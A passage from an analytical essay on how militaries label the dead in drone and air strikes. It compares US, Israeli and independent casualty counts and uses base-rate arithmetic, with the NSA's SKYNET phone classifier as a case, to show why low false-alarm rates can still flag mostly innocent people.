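The slides show the EKIA label, but the explanation of how it was applied comes from the leaker. He said the dead were labelled EKIA unless evidence showed that they were not military-age males or not enemy fighters. In his view, the practice treated being near a target as evidence. He thought the unnamed dead were most likely groups of men or teenage boys, struck because intelligence suggested the target might be among them.

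The military could label a dead man an enemy before confirming who he was. In the autumn of 2012, a drone fired at a man whom analysts took to be Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The military's summary recorded one enemy killed in action, while confirmation that he was Munib was still "pending". NATO then announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib in an operation dated several days after the drone strike. Perhaps NATO disguised an American strike as a joint operation, or perhaps the drone killed someone else, whom the military had labelled an enemy because it mistook him for Munib.

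The slides do not support treating the share of unintended deaths as a share of innocent people, as news reports often did. A Taliban commander may travel with bodyguards and other fighters, whom an attacker may lawfully kill without having set out to find them. He may also travel with relatives, or share a house with neighbours who have no part in the war. All of them would be "not the intended target". ProPublica's *What You Need to Know About the Latest Drone Revelations*, an interview with two of The Intercept's reporters, says that the others were not necessarily innocent and that it is "just not clear who they were". The figure of nearly nine in ten is therefore the share of deaths that depended on a second judgement, about people the mission had not been planned to target. Some of them may have been civilians and some fighters, but the military recorded them all as enemies.

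The account of the labelling rule rests on one anonymous source who opposed the programme, and the Pentagon, the White House and Special Operations Command declined to comment, The Intercept reported. But the account matches what officials had told the *Times* about a different campaign three years earlier. The leaked papers also contain one official count of incidents with civilian casualties, which gives 14 for a special operations task force that ran more than 2,000 missions across Afghanistan in a year. The source called that count "highly suspect".

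In the same five months, 27 Haymaker raids captured 61 people, 13 of them jackpots, and killed two. Soldiers can question a captive and release him if they have the wrong man, so a raid gives them a chance to correct the label. After an airstrike, they depend on intercepted calls, informants and camera footage to check it.

### Two counts of the dead in Gaza

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, two parts of the Israeli military counted dead militants in different ways. A 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the *Guardian* made it possible to compare the two counts. The army also reportedly used an AI system, Lavender, to mark suspected fighters in this war, so the reliability of the army's labels also matters for judging such software.

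+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a classified database kept by the Military Intelligence Directorate. It listed 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 analysts had marked 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. They had attached a specific piece of intelligence to each name marked as certainly dead. The journalists obtained the totals but not the names or the intelligence.

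The army's Southern Command had kept an older tally without names. In late 2024 it stood at about 17,000, nearly twice the database count several months later.

| Who counted | When | Militants killed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Command | Late 2024 | About 17,000 | Largely officers' reports, without names |
| Military Intelligence Directorate | May 2025 | 7,330 certain and 1,570 probable | Each death matched to a listed person |
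| Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials, quoted by the analyst Muhammad Shehada | December 2024 | About 6,500, including political members | The groups' own estimate |

An official security source said that early in the war the army had relied on "commanders saying 'I killed five terrorists'". An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". He said his brigade's claims implied that it had killed 200 per cent of the Hamas operatives in its area, a tally that is clearly wrong even without any information about the individual dead.

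Officers also had a reason to report high numbers. According to three sources, Yossi Sariel, then commander of the signals intelligence unit 8200, sent subordinates a daily graph of militants killed, known as the "war dashboard". Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former ombudsman for soldiers' complaints, said that under such a measure "the more you killed, the more you succeeded", and that officers lied as a result. In April 2024 the newspaper Israel Hayom reported that members of a parliamentary committee had checked the army's data and concluded that the army had inflated its count of dead militants to reach a ratio of two civilians to each militant.

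The newspaper *Haaretz* found a similar gap in one division's figures. An officer told it that a commander had announced 200 dead militants in the Netzarim Corridor, a strip of land that Israeli troops had cleared across Gaza, when "only 10 were confirmed as known Hamas operatives". According to the officer, whom Middle East Eye quoted, soldiers were supposed to photograph bodies when possible and send the evidence to intelligence staff, who would verify that the dead were militants or at least that the army had killed them. Another officer had told *Haaretz* earlier in 2024 that in practice a terrorist was "anyone the IDF has killed in the areas in which its forces operate", Common Dreams reported.

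The figure of 10 out of 200 comes from one unnamed officer. *Israel media report accuses troops of indiscriminate killing of Gaza civilians*, an AFP story from December 2024, noted that no one had independently verified the allegations and that the army rejected them. Fox disputed the newspaper's story in a blog post titled *Haaretz*, writing that nothing he saw or heard on a visit to the corridor with the Israeli army resembled the soldiers' accounts. His visit is some evidence about the conduct of the troops he met, but he could not have checked the labels of people who were already dead. Even if the officer was right, some of the other 190 may have been fighters whose bodies nobody photographed or whose names were missing from the army's files. As with Haymaker, the lack of a confirmed identity doesn't show whether a person was a fighter or a civilian.

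The database has the opposite problem, because it counts only people whom analysts could name. According to the intelligence sources, it leaves out Hamas and Islamic Jihad members whose bodies nobody could identify, and people who fought without belonging to either group. Both would be fighters in the sense used here. It also omits Hamas mayors and ministers, whom Israel treats as legitimate targets, but holding a civil office does not make someone a fighter. The sources therefore expected that more than 8,900 militants had died. The database could also contain errors, because it was based on captured documents that the journalists could not verify.

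These omissions affect the headline figure of 83 per cent. The journalists took the Gaza health ministry's count at the time, about 53,000 dead, and treated everyone except the 8,900 as a civilian. The civilian share would fall to 74 per cent if the database had missed 5,000 fighters, and to 68 per cent if the army's field tally of 17,000 were right. The journalists replied that the share could also be higher, since studies suggested that the ministry had missed many deaths. "At least 83 per cent" is therefore too firm, but most of the dead would be civilians even by the army's own tally.

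The army gave two different answers to these findings. In its first statement, from late July 2025, it did not dispute the numbers and said only that counting dead militants was a complex process that drew on many sources. When the *Guardian* asked about the same data three weeks later, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its reply, called the figures "incorrect" and said they did not reflect the data in its systems. It did not say which figures were wrong or supply others, and a spokesperson did not immediately explain why the answers differed. But the army had confirmed that the database existed.

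The official numbers are still not much clearer. In January 2026, Fabian reported in *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas* that the army now accepted a total of around 70,000 deaths but was still reviewing how many were fighters. Before the October 2025 ceasefire, it had claimed to have killed at least 22,000 fighters. In July 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* reported that neither the army nor the government had published comprehensive figures. The newspaper estimated from partial data that civilians made up at least 60 per cent of those the army killed in 2023 and 2024, and probably a substantially larger share from January 2025 until the ceasefire.

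### Doubt in the law and in the records

Article 50 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but both accept the underlying duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Tayler listed attacks that fail to make this distinction among those the laws of war prohibit.

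The presumption applies to the decision to attack and does not govern how a military keeps its records. An officer who had good reason to think a man was a fighter may have acted lawfully even if the man turns out to have been a civilian. A government could therefore argue that its records may use whatever default is most accurate on average. But commanders and courts need those records to find out whether attackers respected the presumption. If an attacker ignores real doubt and kills an unidentified man, a default of "fighter" means the death is recorded as a successful strike. ODNI's stated rule avoids this by counting doubtful cases as non-combatants.

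### How the default inflates recorded precision

A short calculation shows how much a default of "fighter" can hide. Suppose that a share *p* of the people killed were fighters, and treat everyone killed as someone the attackers had flagged, so that *p* is the true precision. Suppose also that reviewers find out about each dead civilian, and correct the label, with probability *q*. The record will then count all the fighters as fighters, along with every civilian whom the reviewers did not clear:

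recorded precision = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If strikes killed 60 fighters and 40 civilians, and reviewers cleared one civilian in ten (*q* = 0.1), they would clear 4 civilians and record the other 96 people as fighters. Recorded precision would be 96 per cent. If the strikes instead killed 30 fighters and 70 civilians, the reviewers would clear 7 civilians and recorded precision would be 93 per cent. True precision would have halved, from 60 to 30 per cent, but recorded precision would have fallen by only three percentage points. If the strikes had killed no fighters, recorded precision would still be 90 per cent.

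The formula can also be written as 1 − *q*(1 − *p*), which makes the reason easier to see. Any change in true precision is multiplied by *q* in the record, so when *q* is 0.1, a 30-point fall in true precision appears as a 3-point fall.

Commanders would struggle to interpret even that small fall. With only 100 deaths, the difference between 4 and 7 cleared civilians could easily be chance. It could also come from better investigation. If 60 of the dead were fighters in both periods, but reviewers raised the share of civilians they cleared from 10 to 17.5 per cent, they would clear 7 of the 40 civilians instead of 4, and the record would look the same as if the targeting had become much worse.

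Working backwards, the same recorded figure is compatible with very different campaigns:

| Share of dead civilians whom reviewers clear | True precision if the record shows 96 per cent |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 20 per cent |

These clearance rates are invented, and nobody outside the US government knows the real one. But the recorded figure is realistic, since ODNI's totals imply that between 95 and 98 per cent of the dead were combatants. If analysts did count doubtful cases as non-combatants, the true share could be as high as that or higher, because some of the doubtful dead would have been fighters. If many of the labels came from the default that officials described to the *Times*, the true share could be any of the values in the table's right-hand column. The CIA's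 record of one civilian among 600 dead suggests about 10 civilian deaths if the agency identified one dead civilian in ten, and about 100 if it identified one in a hundred.

The calculation assumes that reviewers clear all civilians at the same rate. Dead men are harder to recognise as civilians than dead children, so *q* is probably below average for men, and the record is even less sensitive to mistakes about them.

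## Why do the casualty counts disagree?

Estimates of how many civilians American strikes killed outside recognised war zones between January 2009 and the end of 2015 range from 64 to 801. The official range, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), was 64 to 116. Three outside groups that tracked the same campaigns counted more. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, reported 380 to 801 in *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016). New America, a Washington think tank, counted 216 to 254, according to yearly figures in Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016). Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) estimated 207 for Pakistan and Yemen alone.

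| Count, 2009 to 2015 | Strikes | Civilian deaths | All deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | 473 | 64–116 | 2,436–2,697 | 2.4–4.7 per cent |
| Long War Journal | About 470 | 207 | Not given | About 8 per cent |
| New America | 486 | 216–254 | Not given | About 8–10 per cent |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Not given | 380–801 | At least 2,753 | About 14 per cent, at most 29 |

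The civilian shares for Long War Journal and New America are rough because they use the official death toll as the denominator. The Bureau's minimum figures give 14 per cent. Dividing its highest civilian figure by its lowest death toll gives 29 per cent, the highest share possible from its data. None of these totals separates signature strikes from personality strikes.

The outside groups disagree mainly about Pakistan. Woods (2016), the journalist who set up the Bureau's drone project, gives their counts of civilian deaths. For Yemen, New America has 87 to 93, Long War Journal 107 and the Bureau 124. For Pakistan, New America has 129 to 161, Long War Journal 100 and the Bureau 256. The Bureau's figure for Pakistan is more than twice Long War Journal's, although Woods described the three groups' tallies as similar.

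The totals cannot show whether officials labelled the extra civilians in the Bureau's count as combatants or never recorded their deaths. The Bureau called its minimum death toll "strikingly similar" to the official one, which suggests that the two sides agree on how many people died and disagree only on who they were. However, subtracting the Bureau's 380 civilians from its 2,753 dead leaves 2,373 people, one more than the official minimum of 2,372 combatants. That match is probably a coincidence, but it means that the extra civilians could be missing from the official record altogether.

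### How the outside groups count

New America's researchers counted deaths from news reports they considered credible and did not investigate the strikes themselves. *A Meta-Study of Drone Strike Casualties* (Singh, 2013) describes their rules. They recorded the dead as militants if at least two reports did so and the others used a neutral word such as "people". They recorded the dead as civilians if at least two outlets explicitly mentioned civilians, women or children. If only one outlet mentioned them, or the reports were too contradictory, they recorded the dead as "unknown".

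Long War Journal had no separate category for unidentified people. Its staff counted as civilians only those whom reports specifically described that way, and counted everyone else as militants (Long War Journal, 2009). The US government's own records reportedly also counted unidentified men as militants. New America was then doing the reverse, counting the reported militants and treating everyone else as civilians. The Long War Journal writer guessed that the true share of civilians was about halfway between the two results, at 18 to 20 per cent.

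The Bureau used more local sources, along with court papers, leaked documents and its own field investigations. It gave a range when the count was uncertain. If a single report listed six civilian deaths and others contradicted it, the Bureau added zero to the minimum and six to the maximum.

Columbia Law School's Human Rights Clinic tested these methods in 2012 by recounting the deaths in Pakistan in 2011 from the three groups' own press sources. When reports disagreed about whether a dead person was a militant, the clinic allowed for both possibilities. Singh put its results beside the others:

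| Pakistan, 2011 | Civilians | Unknown | All deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long War Journal | 30 | No such class | 435 | 7 per cent |
| New America | 57–65 | 32–37 | 392–604 | 9–17 per cent |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 52–146 | No such class | 447–660 | 8–33 per cent |
| Columbia Law School | 72–155 | No such class | 456–661 | 11–34 per cent |

The four counts drew on much of the same journalism, so their rules for handling doubt explain a good deal of the spread. For example, in New America's lower figures, civilians made up 15 per cent of the 392 people killed if the 32 unknown dead were all militants, and 23 per cent if they were all civilians.

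Singh suggested taking the overlap between the ranges as common ground. For Pakistan since 2004, New America's highest share was 15 per cent and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's lowest was 12. But the counts are not independent, so the overlap is not reassuring. Researchers at Stanford and New York University, whose work Singh summarises, found that reporters for the major outlets and wire services tended to spend more time with military and intelligence officials, and so were more likely to repeat the official account. If one official tells two news agencies that the dead were militants, New America's rule is to record them as militants. The Bureau's staff warned in notes to its *Pakistan* data that the press describes many of the dead merely as "a militant" and that nobody knows whether they belonged to any group. If officials mislabelled these men, the outside counts may contain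 the same mistake.

Interviews near the strike sites provide more independent evidence. The Bureau's reporters, working with the *Sunday Times*, found that 12 strikes in Pakistan had killed 57 civilians. Associated Press reporters counted 56 civilians and 138 militants killed in ten strikes, a civilian share of 29 per cent. That roughly matches the highest share in the Bureau's data, but ten strikes are a small sample, and reporters may prefer to investigate strikes where they have heard that civilians died. Witnesses can also be wrong about whether a neighbour was a militant, or too frightened of an armed group to name its members.

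### The official objections

ODNI attributed the gap partly to intelligence that was available to its analysts but not to outsiders. It also said that armed groups planted false stories in the local media, which some outside counts relied on.

The argument about intelligence is sound in principle, since an intercepted call can reveal something that a dead man's neighbours never knew. Singh also notes that al-Qaeda and the Taliban have used propaganda, exploiting inflated civilian tolls and denying the deaths of their commanders. But ODNI discussed no specific incidents, so nobody outside the government could check whether its intelligence had resolved any disputed case.

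Two attacks are hard to fit into the official range. At least 35 civilians died in the March 2011 attack on the meeting at Datta Khel, by Woods's account, and 41 died when a cruise missile hit a camp in Yemen in December 2009. Woods wrote that these two attacks alone killed more civilians than the government had admitted for all seven years. The sum, 76, exceeds the official minimum of 64 but not the maximum of 116. If ODNI counted both attacks in full, its maximum leaves 40 civilian deaths for the other 471 strikes.

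The attack in Yemen also shows that access to intelligence does not guarantee a correct count. Yemeni members of parliament who visited the site found the burnt remains of a camp where several poor families had been living. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a leaked American record of a meeting between General Petraeus and Yemen's president showed the US government had not known about the civilian deaths.

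The Bureau had also collected the names of 213 civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama, almost twice the official maximum for all countries combined. A name does not prove that someone was a civilian, and officials contested some of these cases. Tariq Khan, 16, attended a meeting in Islamabad in October 2011 about civilian deaths from drone strikes. A few days later, missiles hit the car he was in, killing him and his younger cousin. An anonymous US official acknowledged the strike but denied that the two were children and called the people in the car militants. Even so, the official range can be right only if the government had good evidence against nearly half or more of the 213 people.

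The public record of disputes over who was a civilian is probably one-sided. Journalists can show that officials labelled a civilian as a fighter, but when the government believes journalists have counted a fighter as a civilian, it rarely publishes its intelligence. Long War Journal concluded that either the official estimate or the higher ones could be correct, and that nobody could reconcile them without data on each strike.

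### Somalia

In March 2019 Amnesty International's *The hidden US war in Somalia* presented evidence that 14 civilians had died in five incidents in Lower Shabelle, the region around the capital. Africa Command replied that it had killed no civilians in more than 100 strikes since 2017, and a defence official told reporters he was "very confident" of this, according to Air Force Times (2019). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reported that officials confirmed the United States had carried out the strikes, so the dispute was over whether the dead were civilians.

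Amnesty relied on interviews with survivors, 142 of them according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. Brian Castner, an Amnesty adviser, was most troubled that the researchers had found 14 deaths in only five strikes after examining a small part of the country. But Amnesty had picked strikes in which people reported civilian deaths, so its average of nearly three deaths per strike does not apply to the others.

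Africa Command's certainty lasted about two weeks, until it admitted in April 2019 that the strike near El Buur a year earlier had killed a woman and a child. In February 2020, Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, published a database of 61 incidents since 2007 in which US action had allegedly harmed civilians in Somalia. In 31 of these, either Africa Command had confirmed the harm, or Airwars had at least two credible sources and military action nearby was confirmed or likely. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reported that Airwars put the deaths in those 31 incidents at 71 to 139, while Africa Command still admitted only two.

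Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School found that Africa Command had assessed 37 reports of civilian harm in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing a single civilian witness. A spokesman told The Intercept that the command could not reach areas controlled by al-Shabab and had other ways to assess allegations. Those areas were dangerous, but Amnesty and Airwars had shown that outsiders could find witnesses or local reports from Somalia. General Stephen Townsend, who led the command in 2020, had accused Airwars in 2017 of making claims "often unsupported by fact" that helped the Islamic State. By 2020 his staff were reviewing several closed cases because of evidence Airwars had sent them.

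By September 2021 the United States had admitted killing five civilians in Somalia, according to Piper and Dyke (2021), who compiled two decades of figures for Airwars. It admitted another death in the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which the Pentagon sent to Congress in 2026. After civil society groups supplied information about the El Buur strike, Africa Command re-examined the video with new methods, conducted more interviews and concluded that the strike had also killed a civilian "teenage male". He may be the student in the pickup, although Somali sources gave the student's age as 20. Correcting his label took more than seven years and at least three reviews of the strike.

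In Jamaame, a town in southern Somalia, the disagreement was over whether US strikes were responsible. Explosions destroyed homes and a Quranic school there on 15 November 2025. Reporters for The Guardian (2026) concluded from photographs, video, X-rays of shrapnel wounds and witness accounts that US drones had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. Africa Command had announced air strikes in the area that day. It eventually reviewed the incident and found that the evidence did not meet its threshold for concluding that US strikes had caused the harm, according to *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia*.

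Africa Command's finding concerned who caused the deaths, not whether the victims were civilians. Somali troops, including a unit that American forces had trained, were fighting al-Shabab around Jamaame at the time. Four witnesses told Drop Site News (2025) about shelling as well as bombing, and the outlet attributed at least 11 civilian deaths to the air strikes and the ground troops together. Airwars has collected reports of at least 21 deaths, with some sources blaming American aircraft and others blaming Somali soldiers or clan militias. The Guardian's witnesses were sure the missiles had come from the air. Their evidence makes American responsibility likely, but it doesn't show how many people each force killed.

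Propaganda also affected the reporting, though perhaps not as ODNI would have expected. Al-Shabab's news agency was among the first to report 12 dead civilians, including eight children, and the Guardian's investigation arrived at the same minimum seven months later. A cautious analyst would have distrusted al-Shabab's claim, but a group with an interest in publicising civilian deaths will publicise real ones too.

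The military counts a reported incident if it judges it "more likely than not" that US operations harmed civilians. This is a sensible way to decide a single case, but adding up the decisions can produce a misleading total. Suppose investigators judge ten incidents, each with a 40 per cent chance of being genuine. On average four will be genuine, but the official count will be zero. If each had a 60 per cent chance, the official count would be ten, although on average only six would be genuine. When investigators can't visit the sites or interview witnesses, they will probably rate many genuine incidents below the threshold, so the total will tend to be too low. The Bureau's ranges avoid this problem by recording the uncertainty, but they are often too wide to be much use.

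Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). The command stopped publishing casualty figures in May 2025, so most of these strikes have no official casualty count that others could dispute.

### Three strikes in Yemen, 2025

In the same report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that its operations in 2025 had killed 153 civilians, all in three air strikes in Yemen that April. Singh and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters that it had counted two civilian deaths for 2024. A strike on the capital, Sanaa, killed five, one on the port of Ras Isa killed 80, and one near Saada killed 68 at a migrant detention centre. The tolls at Ras Isa and Saada are among the largest civilian tolls the United States has ever admitted.

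The official figures for these three strikes are close to those from outside groups. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives a minimum of 84 deaths at Ras Isa, four more than the Pentagon's count. Airwars' initial assessment of the Sanaa strike found three or four deaths, fewer than the Pentagon's five. The larger disagreement is over how many incidents to count. Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the seven-week campaign. The Pentagon has so far accepted three of those incidents and was still assessing another 15 in February 2026.

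The Pentagon conducted no site visits or witness interviews for any of the three strikes because the area was contested. It still accepted 153 deaths, based on intelligence, imagery and public sources, so the military can acknowledge deaths without access to the site. It probably helped that the victims were in obviously civilian places and that Airwars had sent the military all three cases. A strike on a few unknown men on a rural road in Somalia leaves far less evidence of who they were.

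A government's definitions can also reduce its civilian casualty count to zero. The Pentagon reported no civilian casualties from its 2025 strikes on what it calls "narco-terrorists" in the Western Hemisphere, and in the same passage referred readers to its legal definitions of civilians and combatants. If a government classes everyone aboard a boat as a lawful target, it won't count any of their deaths as civilian. Airwars criticised the report for leaving out the boat campaign.

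### Misidentified targets and bystanders

A count of civilian deaths includes both civilians misidentified as targets and bystanders killed beside a correctly identified target. Only the misidentified civilians are false alarms, so even an agreed count would not give the number of classification errors.

Suppose 100 people die in a campaign and 14 of them are civilians, roughly the Bureau's minimum share. If all 14 were bystanders, everyone the attackers aimed at was a fighter and their precision was 100 per cent. If the attackers aimed at all 14, their precision was 86 per cent. The previous section calculated recorded precision as if everyone killed had been a target, which is a fair simplification for a group of men in a truck but not for a family in a house.

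Bystanders probably account for a large part of the outside counts. Of the 411 to 890 civilians the Bureau counted in Pakistan between 2004 and mid-2013, 167 to 197 were children, or between a fifth and a half. Attackers do not usually mistake young children for fighters, although they may mistake teenagers for them. Woods points out that more than 60 per cent of CIA strikes in Pakistan hit domestic buildings, where families are likely to be near the target. He adds that the laws of war permit greater risk to civilians when the target is more valuable, so a campaign against senior commanders could kill many civilians without misidentifying anyone.

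Outside researchers, like official investigators, have trouble recognising dead men as civilians. New America's researchers have a reason to record civilians when a press report mentions women or children, but often not when it mentions only men. The outside counts therefore probably capture collateral harm better than misidentification.

Some deaths fit either category, depending on what the attackers believed. In August 2012 Salem bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda, went out at night to meet three fighters who had come looking for him. He took his cousin, a policeman, for protection, and American missiles killed all five men while they argued. The drone's crew misidentified two people if they took all five for fighters, but nobody if they realised that two of the men were outsiders and fired anyway. Unnamed Yemeni officials first claimed that all the dead belonged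 to al-Qaeda, and the family later said that another official had called the strike a mistake. Even an accurate count of two civilian deaths would not show whether the crew had misidentified them.

The two large attacks in Yemen in 2025 have the same ambiguity. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants both investigated as possible war crimes. Most of the dead at Ras Isa worked at the port, which the Americans attacked deliberately. Their deaths raise legal questions about the target and the expected harm, but they do not suggest that analysts mistook individual workers for fighters. At Saada, the attackers may have misidentified the building. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that the Red Cross had routinely visited the centre and that Central Command should have known it was off-limits. The Pentagon's report does not explain what the attackers thought the building was.

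The counts do support the modest conclusion that reported civilian deaths fell steeply during the Obama years. New America's figures work out at nearly two civilian deaths per strike in 2009 and about one for every 20 strikes in 2015, and the Bureau also recorded a sharp decline. A trend within one count is more reliable than a comparison between counts, because each count's rules stay roughly the same from year to year. But the attack on the camp in Yemen accounts for about 40 per cent of New America's 2009 total, and the later decline could reflect better identification, fewer strikes on houses or simply less reporting from the places that were hit.

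Zenko (2016), in *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, averaged the three outside counts for all strikes since 2002 and got 4,189 militants and 474 civilians, a civilian share of about 10 per cent. This share is not an error rate, because it includes bystanders, whose deaths were not classification errors, and probably leaves out some civilian men whom the press had called militants. These two problems bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

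The 2026 Pentagon report shows that more detailed disclosure can narrow the disagreement. It gave a date and a place for each accepted strike, so Airwars could compare its own figures incident by incident, which nobody could do with ODNI's totals. Measuring misidentification would also require knowing whether the attackers believed, before they fired, that each person killed was a fighter.

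## Why can a very low false alarm rate still flag mostly innocent people?

Precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, depends on both how rare fighters are and how often the classifier errs. If a program wrongly flags one person in 10,000 but searches tens of millions of people, it will produce thousands of false alarms, and there may be only a few hundred fighters to find. The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced this problem in 2012 when it tested SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani phone records. The leaked results include measured error rates, which nobody has published for signature strikes. But the NSA was looking for al-Qaeda's couriers, and no public evidence connects the program to a strike.

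### From error rates to precision

Suppose that a share *b* of a population are fighters (the base rate), that a classifier misses a share *m* of them (the miss rate), and that it wrongly flags a share *f* of the civilians (the false alarm rate). The fighters it flags then make up *b*(1 − *m*) of the population, and the civilians it flags make up (1 − *b*)*f*. Precision is the first group divided by the two groups together:

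precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

This applies Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim given a piece of evidence. In the invented valley of 100 men, 20 of them fighters, the analysts missed 25 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the civilians. The probability that a flagged man was a fighter is therefore 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.08), or 65 per cent, the same result as in the table of the valley.

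Suppose the same analysts move to a district of 10,000 men, again including 20 fighters. They still flag 15 of the fighters, but they also flag 10 per cent of the other 9,980 men, or 998 civilians. Precision falls from 65 per cent to 1.5 per cent, although their error rates have not changed.

The same rule is often easier to use with ratios:

fighters per civilian among the flagged = fighters per civilian in the population × (1 − *m*)/*f*

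The last factor, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a fighter than a civilian. For these analysts it is 0.75/0.1, or 7.5. The valley has four civilians for every fighter, so most of the people flagged there are fighters. The district has 499 civilians for every fighter, so the same ratio leaves about 67 flagged civilians for each flagged fighter. Fighters make up most of the people flagged only when the likelihood ratio is larger than the number of civilians per fighter.

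### The SKYNET experiment

Al-Qaeda's leaders used couriers to carry messages, and the CIA located Osama bin Laden by tracking one courier through phone records, according to The Intercept (2015). *SKYNET* (2012), a set of NSA slides dated 5 June that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published, describes an attempt to find more couriers using the phone records of a few known ones. The NSA had metadata (records of calls and locations, but not what people said) for about 55 million phones in Pakistan. The researchers looked for "different people using phones in similar ways" rather than tracing who had called the known couriers.

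The 80 features calculated for each phone described its owner's travel, contacts and weekly routine. Couriers, for example, connected to more cell towers than typical users because they travelled more.

The researchers had only seven courier phones to learn from, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. That was too few to set several aside for testing, so they trained the program on six, checked how highly it scored the seventh, and repeated this until each phone had been the test case. For comparison, they drew 100,000 Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target.

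Their first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and scored other phones by how close they came to that average. In early trials it had an equal error rate of 10 to 20 per cent, meaning that at one threshold its miss rate and false alarm rate were equal and in that range. It did "much worse" when the researchers tested it on a harder comparison group, phones they had seen in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the other phones, or 43 per cent if it used only the features labelled "outgoing". A false alarm rate therefore depends on which innocent people the testers choose, and it tends to be higher for people who travel the same roads as the couriers than for people who live very differently.

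The researchers did far better with a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and combines their answers into a score. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features. With the threshold again set to miss half the couriers, the forest flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones.

To get more training examples, the researchers searched a collection of NSA reports for the word "courier". They extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these phones to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent at the same miss rate.

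| Training examples | Method | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | Top 100 phones already under surveillance | Top 500 phones already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random choice | 50 per cent | 0.13 expected | 0.64 expected |
| Known couriers | Closeness to average, all features | 20 per cent | Not given | Not given |
| Known couriers | Closeness to average, outgoing features | 43 per cent | Not given | Not given |
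| Known couriers | Random forest | 0.18 per cent | 1 | 5 |
| Known couriers and phones from reports | Random forest | 0.008 per cent | 6 | 21 |

The forest had clearly learned something. The slides give its mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by each held-out courier's position in the ranking. The first forest scored about 1/10, so at least one held-out courier must have ranked in the top nine among some 100,000 phones. With the extra training phones, the score fell to 1/14.

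But the error rates come from very few cases. A false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent among 100,000 phones is eight phones. Another random sample could easily have produced four or fifteen, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.016 per cent. The miss rate is even less certain. If the program found four of the seven couriers, the 95 per cent interval for its true miss rate runs from about 10 to 82 per cent.

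The assumption that all 100,000 random phones belonged to innocent people distorted the results much less. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a sample of that size would contain only about two of them. At worst, about one of the eight apparent false alarms was a real courier, which would make the true false alarm rate slightly lower than the researchers reported.

### What the rates mean for 55 million phones

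Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many couriers there were, so the table uses two assumed totals, 1,000 and 100, among the 55 million phones. The program misses half of the couriers in each case.

| False alarm rate | Couriers in the population | Couriers flagged | Other people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 per cent | 1,000 | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5 per cent |
| 0.18 per cent | 100 | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05 per cent |
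| 0.008 per cent | 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10 per cent |
| 0.008 per cent | 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1 per cent |

The better forest is a very good detector by ordinary standards. It flags 50% of couriers' phones and 0.008% of other phones, a likelihood ratio of 6,250. But if there are 1,000 couriers, there are about 55,000 other phones for each one, so the forest raises nearly nine false alarms (55,000/6,250) for every courier it finds.

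To reach 90 per cent precision with 1,000 couriers and the same miss rate, the program could wrongly flag only about 55 of the country's 55 million phones, or one in a million. A test on 100,000 phones is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the test had produced no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as three in 100,000, which would mean 1,650 false alarms nationwide.

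Whether 10 per cent precision is good enough depends on what the agency does with the results. An analyst who picked phones at random would find one courier in 55,000, so a list on which one phone in ten belongs to a courier greatly helps in deciding whom to investigate. If a military targeted everyone on the same list, it would attack nearly nine people who were not couriers for each one who was.

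This experiment counts anyone flagged who is not an al-Qaeda courier as a false alarm, so some of the 4,400 could have been Taliban fighters with similar habits rather than civilians. But a courier is not automatically a lawful target. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* points out that belonging to a suspect network, which is the kind of result SKYNET produced, is not enough to make someone targetable. The precision figures therefore measure only the share of flagged people who were couriers, and the share whom an attacker could lawfully have killed might be higher or lower.

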